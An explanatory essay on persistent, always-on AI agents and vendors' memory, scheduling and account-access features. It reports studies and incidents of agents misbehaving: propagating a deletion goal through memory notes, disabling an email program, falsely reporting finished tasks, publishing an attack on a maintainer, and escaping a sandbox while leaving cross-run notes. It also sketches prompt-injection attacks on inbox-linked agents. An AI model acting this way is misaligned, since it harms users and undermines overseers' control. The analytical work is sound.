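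Even harmless remembered preferences can affect unrelated work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) compared agents with no memories, neutral memories and memories of a personal trait such as impatience. In one case, an agent had a memory that the user liked to skim novels and was asked to merge two large product catalogues. The agent might choose a "quick" check of the data when the job needed a thorough one.

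Across eight models, agents moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings in the wrong direction with the biased memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible, so these are worst cases. Part of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" appearing in both the memory and the tool. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, the effect fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4, but it stayed well above the level for neutral memories.

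The translator might see the same thing if the agent saved "prefers short messages" after a chat about dinner plans and later left the payment terms out of a quotation to keep it short. Dabas and colleagues found that memory products often make this more likely by storing the preference as a general rule, without the context it came from.

Agents that learn from feedback may change more abruptly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store highly rated interactions and look up similar ones for each new task. A customer service agent could learn this way that refunds please people and start refunding purchases that don't qualify. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an earlier study of such agents, recorded no unsafe actions by models without memory in one set of tests. With memory, an agent in a service job behaved safely for a long time and then suddenly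 got much worse at round 60, so checking its first 50 decisions would have given its owner no warning.

### Agents that revise their own values

None of these experiments quite tests Herd's prediction that an agent's values would effectively change as it stored its own conclusions. Several researchers have come closer by letting agents edit a written description of who they are, much as an OpenClaw agent can with SOUL.md.

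*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes programming agents that started with different written values, such as openness or conservation. In some runs, the agents could revise these values after each round of work and keep the changes for the next. The revised values became longer and more specific to the task. The agents' scores also became more alike, and the gap between the best and worst sets of values was about three times as wide when the values stayed fixed. The scores measured the quality of the agents' programs, not whom the agents would help or harm.

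In Ng, Joshi and colleagues' *MicroVerse* (2026), 25 simulated characters, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, competed for water on a grid. Each had a fixed original identity and a current one that it could revise after reflecting on its memories. Across nine runs, the characters added 111 moral rules to their identities, and 27 of these were about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The prompt asked the characters to compare their old and current selves, which may have encouraged this kind of writing. Ng and colleagues warn that an edited self-description doesn't prove that a model has acquired a lasting value or acts differently. In a set of shorter runs, at most five of the 25 characters changed their identity.

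*Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small test of whether an owner can undo such a change. An agent started with a description that told it to be careful and admit uncertainty. The researcher replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under the new description, and then restored the original. Some of the change in behaviour remained. This fits how the harness works, since the restored file was only part of what the model read. But the memories recorded that users wanted speed and confidence, so the agent may simply have been giving them what they asked for.

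An owner who notices an unwanted change should check MEMORY.md as well as SOUL.md. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that a person can correct a readable file, but the cause of the change may be spread over many files, and each entry may look harmless.

The most worrying kind of self-written memory would be a note from an agent pursuing something its owner doesn't want. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after such a note is saved in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. In one of their 20 scenarios, the first agent's instructions made it treat a team's wiki folder as a danger that it should delete. The folder wasn't there and the agent had no tool for deleting files, so it left a note in memory. A second agent with ordinary instructions later went to save some work, found the folder and deleted it, along with the only copy of the team's operating guides.

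The second agent carried out the harmful goal in 58% of runs across 11 models when the first agent's instructions stated that goal, and in 18% when they described only what the first agent cared about. Even the 18% may overestimate the effect of values alone, because the one set of values that Das and colleagues quote at length includes the line "you keep working notes on what an environment permits", which comes close to telling the agent to save something.

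The first agent had no way to act in its own session, so its goal had to persist into a later one. In a comparison covering 156 scenario-model pairs, this transfer succeeded in 71% of runs with explicit goals. Without the memory tool, it still succeeded in 11%, because the agents left notes in ordinary files. Some goals also persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work.

However, the researchers had to put the harmful goal into the first agent's instructions, and when they removed it, no transfer occurred. The experiment shows that a later agent may act on an earlier agent's hidden plan, as DeChant feared, but it provides no evidence that agents form such plans by themselves.

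### Agents of Chaos

Reports from deployed agents are more realistic than these experiments, but they rarely include a comparison. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-week test that Steinberger criticised. The six OpenClaw agents ran around the clock on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. They had email accounts, chat and persistent storage, and they could change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

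The OpenClaw agents had a good opportunity to develop projects of their own but rarely did. People started most of the agents' actions and provided most of the direction. An agent could have written itself a list of steps in HEARTBEAT.md and worked through them overnight, but the agents generally asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. OpenClaw's timers often failed during the study, which may partly explain this. But even after fixing the setup, the researchers didn't see agents plan and carry out work this way without explicit instructions.

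The failures that did occur included obeying strangers, revealing private information and repeating actions in a loop. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its entire email program. Some agents also reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

A one-session agent with the same tools could have done most of this. Disabling the email program was a disproportionate response to a request in a conversation, and an agent can falsely report success without any memory of earlier weeks. The study also recorded loops and bad habits that agents passed to one another, and persistence matters more for those. But the study covered two weeks of deliberate interference, so it can't show how an agent would change if left to do ordinary work.

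### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The crabby-rathbun agent, which also called itself MJ Rathbun, attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in a blog post of about 1,100 words after he rejected its code in February 2026. Shambaugh used public GitHub records to reconstruct its activity in the "Forensics and More Fallout" part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours in. The pattern suggests that software was running the account, though a person could have sent the agent a message at any point.

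The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* reproduces the operator's account. The operator said the agent ran on OpenClaw with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work, and schedule its own reminders.

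The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the statement says "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a "not" is missing. The operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent stayed online for another six days.

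The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. Nothing in it recommended attacking people, but a model given the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" in every prompt may well treat a rejected contribution as bullying.

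Whether this case shows drift depends on who wrote the lines about standing down and free speech. The file's standard text invites the agent to update it, and the operator didn't know when those lines had appeared. If the operator wrote them, the agent was following its instructions too eagerly. If the agent added them over several weeks, perhaps after reading other agents' posts on Moltbook, this would be the best example known so far of an agent acquiring new values through memory.

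Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He thinks the operator probably wrote some of the combative lines in the file and the agent added others. Earlier versions of the file could show who wrote which lines. Shambaugh had asked to see its history, but the operator shared only one version and could have altered it.

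Other researchers have treated the drift as more certain than it is. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes thirteen OpenClaw agents that could not edit their own SOUL.md, a precaution against "the personality drift documented" by Shambaugh. The precaution was sensible, but Shambaugh had offered self-editing only as one possible explanation.

A one-session agent with the same SOUL.md, the same accounts and instructions to handle the replies could have written the same post within minutes of the rejection. The timer made this more likely to happen with nobody watching. Stored memory would have been essential only if the agent had written the combative lines in SOUL.md itself.

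### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, seemed to show new goals emerging on a much larger scale. Within days of its launch, posts discussed machine consciousness, announced new religions and expressed hostility towards people. Shapira and colleagues cite a figure of 2.6 million registered agents in the first weeks, although many registrations may not have had an active agent.

Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that attributed an estimated 54% of Moltbook activity to humans posing as bots, but notes that it isn't clear whether they wrote the posts themselves or prompted an agent to write them. The study relied on timing, because agents that post on a heartbeat do so at more regular intervals than people. This method can misjudge an agent with an irregular schedule, and it can't detect an owner who wrote a dramatic SOUL.md and then left the agent alone. The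 researchers didn't trace any of the most widely shared episodes to an agent that was clearly acting by itself.

Even a post that no person prompted would be weak evidence of a new goal. Language models are trained on a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines, and an agent that opens a page full of posts about consciousness is likely to write another. An agent that runs for only one session would probably do the same if shown that page. An agent that kept acting on such a post elsewhere weeks later, and stopped when its owner deleted the memory, would be better evidence.

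### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Das and colleagues, agents that couldn't solve their tasks had searched online for solutions. They used an internal package registry, a store of software for programmers, to leave notes for one another across separate test runs.

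Later agents read these notes and built on them. Das and colleagues describe the board as an improvised but lasting channel that carried an agent's goals into other agents' sessions.

The agents seem to have gone far beyond what OpenAI had allowed in trying to get a good result on the test. The incident doesn't look like a case of agents losing track of a task or slowly forgetting their goal. Months of personal memories had not changed them either, although an agent could pick up a plan from the board that it would not have formed by itself.

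The shared text was probably essential to the agents' coordination. A single agent with the same tools might have escaped and even broken into Hugging Face, but agents in separate runs could hardly have built on each other's work without somewhere to leave messages. They did not need a memory feature for this, just as some of Das and colleagues' agents needed only ordinary files. Testing whether the shared text was essential would require running the same agents without any place that more than one of them could write to.

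OpenAI built and ran the system for testing, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent on someone's home computer will misbehave. An OpenClaw owner usually has one agent or a few, and they work on email and calendars, not on breaking into computers. The closest equivalent at home would be several agents on one gateway that can read each other's conversations, which OpenClaw has allowed by default since September.

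## How vendors adopted memory, schedules and account access

Most of the evidence so far comes from OpenClaw and other open projects, partly because anyone can install them and read their files. By December 2026, an ordinary ChatGPT subscription also included an always-on agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had spent about three years adding memory, schedules and account access to their products, usually one at a time and with limits that OpenClaw didn't have.

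### Memory

OpenAI began storing conversations for developers in November 2023 through the Assistants API. A developer's program created a "thread" and added each new message to it. OpenAI's server kept the history and left the oldest messages out of the prompt when the full history no longer fit. Developers no longer had to write this part of the harness themselves, but a thread covered only one conversation, so a customer's name given in one thread wouldn't be available in the next.

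OpenAI began testing memory that carries over between ChatGPT conversations on 13 February 2024, with a small share of free and Plus users, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. If a parent had mentioned a toddler who loves jellyfish, ChatGPT might later suggest a jellyfish in a party hat for her birthday card. OpenAI released the feature widely on 5 September 2024. On 10 April 2025 it added "chat history", which uses insights ChatGPT gathers from all of a user's past conversations. Paying users got this first, and free users began to get a lighter version in June.

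In November 2024, Google began letting paying users of its Gemini chatbot save facts about themselves, and in February 2025 it began letting Gemini draw on their past chats. Anthropic added memory to Claude for companies in September 2025 and for individual subscribers in October.

Anthropic also released a memory tool for developers in September 2025. The model outputs commands to create, read, edit or delete files, and the developer's program carries them out. As in MemGPT, the model manages its own notes, but the developer decides where to keep them and can refuse a change.

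### Schedules and accounts

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, introduced in January 2025, ran a saved prompt at a set time, for instance to send a news summary every morning. Google added a similar feature to Gemini that June. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. This agent gathers material from a user's apps and files to make documents and presentations, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026). Its scheduled tasks can also start in response to an event, such as feedback arriving by email, and can use connected apps and a browser, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. The client's email that started the translator's OpenClaw agent was the same kind of trigger.

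Google had an early advantage in account access because many of its users already kept their mail and files with it. From September 2023, its chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini) could search a user's Gmail and Drive with the user's permission.

OpenAI released Operator, its first agent that could act on websites, in January 2025. *Introducing Operator*, from OpenAI, describes it as a research preview with its own browser, for Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator took constant screenshots to see where to click and type. According to Futurism's *OpenAI's Agent Has a Problem*, it was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and it handed control to the user when a site required a password. In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which had a full virtual computer. ChatGPT agent also asked permission before "actions of consequence", according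 to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*.

### The always-on agents of 2026

Meta released its Muse agent a few weeks before OpenAI had a comparable product. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded the Muse app about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. Muse can monitor prices, flag calendar conflicts and keep working after the user closes the app.

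OpenAI announced its own always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026 in *Introducing dots*. Each dot has a cloud computer with a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It starts with what ChatGPT's memory holds about the user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots*, OpenAI said that a recurring task might remind someone every Friday to check apartment listings, while a dot can take over the search and report only when it finds a match. A dot may also start a task the user never mentioned. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

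ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), an AI-written summary of an essay, lists Google's Gemini Spark with products from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI that launched or changed significantly during 2026. The summary isn't a strong source on what each product can do, but it gives a fair idea of how crowded the market had become.

### Whether the open projects came first

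The table gives the earliest date for each feature, whether or not it worked together with the others.

| Project or company | Memory | Runs without a new request | Access to the user's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | October 2023 | October 2023, through timed events | None |
| OpenAI | November 2023 for developers, within one thread; February 2024 in ChatGPT | January 2025, scheduled tasks | January 2025, Operator |
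| Google | November 2024, Gemini | June 2025, Gemini | September 2023, searching Gmail and Drive |
| Anthropic | September 2025, Claude | 2026 | April 2025, reading Gmail and calendars |
| Meta | January 2025, its Meta AI chatbot | 2026, Muse | 2026, Muse |
| OpenClaw | By early 2026 | By early 2026 | By early 2026 |

MemGPT, an open project, let a model edit its own memory and run on a timer four months before OpenAI first tested memory in ChatGPT and fifteen months before ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks. But it appeared only a few weeks before OpenAI's stored threads, too late to have led to them. By then ChatGPT also had custom instructions, a text that users write once and that the harness adds to every conversation. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI copied MemGPT, because the need for memory was clear to anyone who had to repeat themselves to a chatbot.

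Vendors had introduced memory, schedules and account access before OpenClaw's first release. OpenAI had combined all three in a limited way two months before that release, in September 2025, with Pulse. This feature researched topics overnight for Pro subscribers, using their past chats and, if they agreed, their email and calendar, but it only prepared a morning briefing. ChatGPT agent could act on websites, but it had no access to ChatGPT's memory at launch.

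OpenClaw's agent could remember its owner, start work without a prompt, and take actions, whereas OpenAI had kept the ability to act separate from the other two. It also ran commands without asking for approval, worked with models from several companies, and kept its memory in files that its owner could edit. Its appeal therefore came partly from new convenience and partly from leaving out the vendors' restrictions.

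### Steinberger's move to OpenAI

Peter Steinberger, who had run OpenClaw, the most popular project of this kind, announced on 14 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents and that OpenAI would continue to support OpenClaw as an open-source project under its new foundation.

OpenAI announced dots seven and a half months later. Like OpenClaw, they remember their users, look for work without a prompt and answer in chat apps. But OpenAI had already built most of the parts for Operator, scheduled tasks and Pulse, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which decisions were Steinberger's. The Indian Express describes dots as a perceived response to Muse, and reports that OpenAI's finance chief accidentally called them Muse in an interview. Dots also differ from OpenClaw in a way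 that affects security, because a dot works on a separate cloud computer unless the user connects their own.

Microsoft's ClawPilot is a clearer example of a vendor adopting the design, because Microsoft built it on OpenClaw itself. Steinberger's move may have mattered more to OpenAI's products, but showing that would require evidence from inside the company, such as design documents or accounts from people who worked on dots.

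### The reasons vendors gave

OpenAI said it first released ChatGPT's memory to a small group of users to learn how useful it was. The announcement discussed privacy and safety separately, as reasons to limit what ChatGPT stored. OpenAI was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as a user's health, unless the user explicitly asked it to.

The best example of a vendor limiting persistence for security is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 without memory because a hostile web page might use prompt injection to make the agent reveal what it had stored about the user. The agent kept its browser and other tools. Anthropic said that before it offered memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, it had tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations or help people get around Claude's safeguards, and had adjusted Claude's responses.

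Operator's limits had more to do with reliability. OpenAI called the agent a research preview that would change with user feedback, and Futurism reports that the company admitted Operator struggled to manage calendars. The approval step meant that a person can catch a wrong date as well as a fraudulent address before an order goes through.

The reason for the slow release of dots is less clear. OpenAI first offered them only to subscribers on its more expensive plans and to organisations that chose to try them. They reached Plus subscribers, along with users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, on 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide, who couldn't use a dot on her own Plus account in September, suggested that safety and cost might both explain the delay. Cost is a plausible explanation because an agent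 that runs continuously needs a lot of computing power, and OpenAI planned to let users add more dots or make them work faster. But Caswell noted that OpenAI hadn't given cost as the reason, and it doesn't seem to have given safety as the reason either. A company can build careful safeguards into a product and still delay it for another reason. The delay in Europe might have had a legal cause, but that is also a guess.

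### What a dot may do without asking

Dots ask for approval much more often than OpenClaw does by default. When a dot has no assigned work, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research. According to Tom's Guide, it can read the user's connected apps while doing this research, but it can't send messages, change anything in those apps or control the browser.

For assigned work, the user writes Custom Rules that let the dot take some actions alone, require approval for others and block the rest. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before a dot does anything that could affect an account or share information. The check compares the action with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Users always have to do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password.

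Suppose the translator used a dot, and the stranger's email with the hidden request for the Berlin client's invoice arrived during proactive research. The dot could read the email but couldn't send the invoice, whereas an OpenClaw agent might already have sent it. The attack could still work if the dot suggested a reply with the invoice attached and the translator approved it without opening the attachment. If a dot can save to memory during proactive research, the email might also poison its memory for a later run.

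### Where the logins are

A dot can use the password manager 1Password to sign in to websites without the model seeing the password. When the agent reaches a login page, it identifies itself, and 1Password asks the user to approve the login and fills it in if they agree. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* describes the same arrangement for Muse, Anthropic's Claude Duet and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. Access covers only the approved login and lasts for one session.

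However, a dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). If the translator approves a login to a client's invoicing site on Monday, the dot may still have access on Thursday. As with the key that NemoClaw hides, a hostile page could still get the dot to misuse a login it can't see, and the Custom Rules and the separate check would have to stop it.

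The arrangement is still safer than storing keys in plain text, as many OpenClaw owners did in early 2026, because someone who misleads a dot can use only the dot's own abilities, and only until the session ends.

OpenAI also offers companies specialist dots with their own identities and credentials, according to The Indian Express. An administrator could give such a dot read access to one system and withdraw it later without changing an employee's login. The dot's changes should also be easier to tell apart from a person's in that system's records. This is harder with a personal dot that logs in as the translator, because the website treats the two as the same user.

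### What users can see and delete

In 2024, ChatGPT kept its memories in a list, and users could delete any of them. Deleting a chat didn't delete the memories that came from it. By mid-2026, users saw a summary of what ChatGPT remembered, which didn't necessarily include every detail or source ChatGPT could draw on, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*. Users could correct the summary. They could also select "Don't mention this again", but this only made ChatGPT less likely to bring something up and didn't delete the original source. Deleting everything in the summary also turned memory off, but it didn't delete past chats.

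A false statement may exist in both a memory and an old chat, and a user has to find both to remove it. ChatGPT helps by sometimes showing sources under an answer, such as a past chat or a connected email. OpenClaw's files are easier to search and delete completely, but the owner has to know which folder they're in. People who would never open that folder are more likely to see a summary on a settings page, even if it shows them less.

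The two products also keep different records of what the agent has done. In December, OpenAI began rolling out an activity view for dots, where users can see what a dot is working on, review recent results and delete assignments. The results may not include every page the dot read or every action it tried. OpenClaw's transcripts can include the prompts and tool calls, but they're stored on the owner's machine, so an agent with access to the folder might change them. A record on a vendor's server should be harder for the agent to alter.

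Keeping records on a vendor's server reduces users' privacy. Futurism reports that OpenAI could store Operator's chats and screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them. An OpenClaw owner can delete the local transcripts immediately, but the model provider may have its own copies of the prompts.

### Tests of the safeguards

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, in simulated workplaces with the default confirmation policy. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI classed 3% of the outcomes as misaligned, compared with 8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the 3% rate may not hold for a dot's ordinary errands. They covered the model and its confirmation policy, so they don't measure how much the separate check or the read-only mode adds.

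No independent test of a dot's safeguards seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A useful test would give a dot and an OpenClaw agent the same hostile inbox for several weeks, ideally with both running the same model. It would need to count the false memories each agent stored, the harmful actions it took, and the legitimate tasks it refused or left waiting for approval.

Outside researchers have repeatedly shown that one hidden instruction can extract data from an inbox linked to ChatGPT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. OpenAI responded with Lockdown Mode, which it offered to companies in February 2026 and to individuals from June. The hidden text still reaches the model, but ordinary code blocks the outgoing requests that an attacker would use to collect the data, and a misled model can't switch off the block. Willison welcomed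 the setting but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT can't fully prevent such theft without it. Lockdown Mode also turns off live access to connected apps and all actions that change them, so a user who wants an agent to answer email overnight would have to leave it off.
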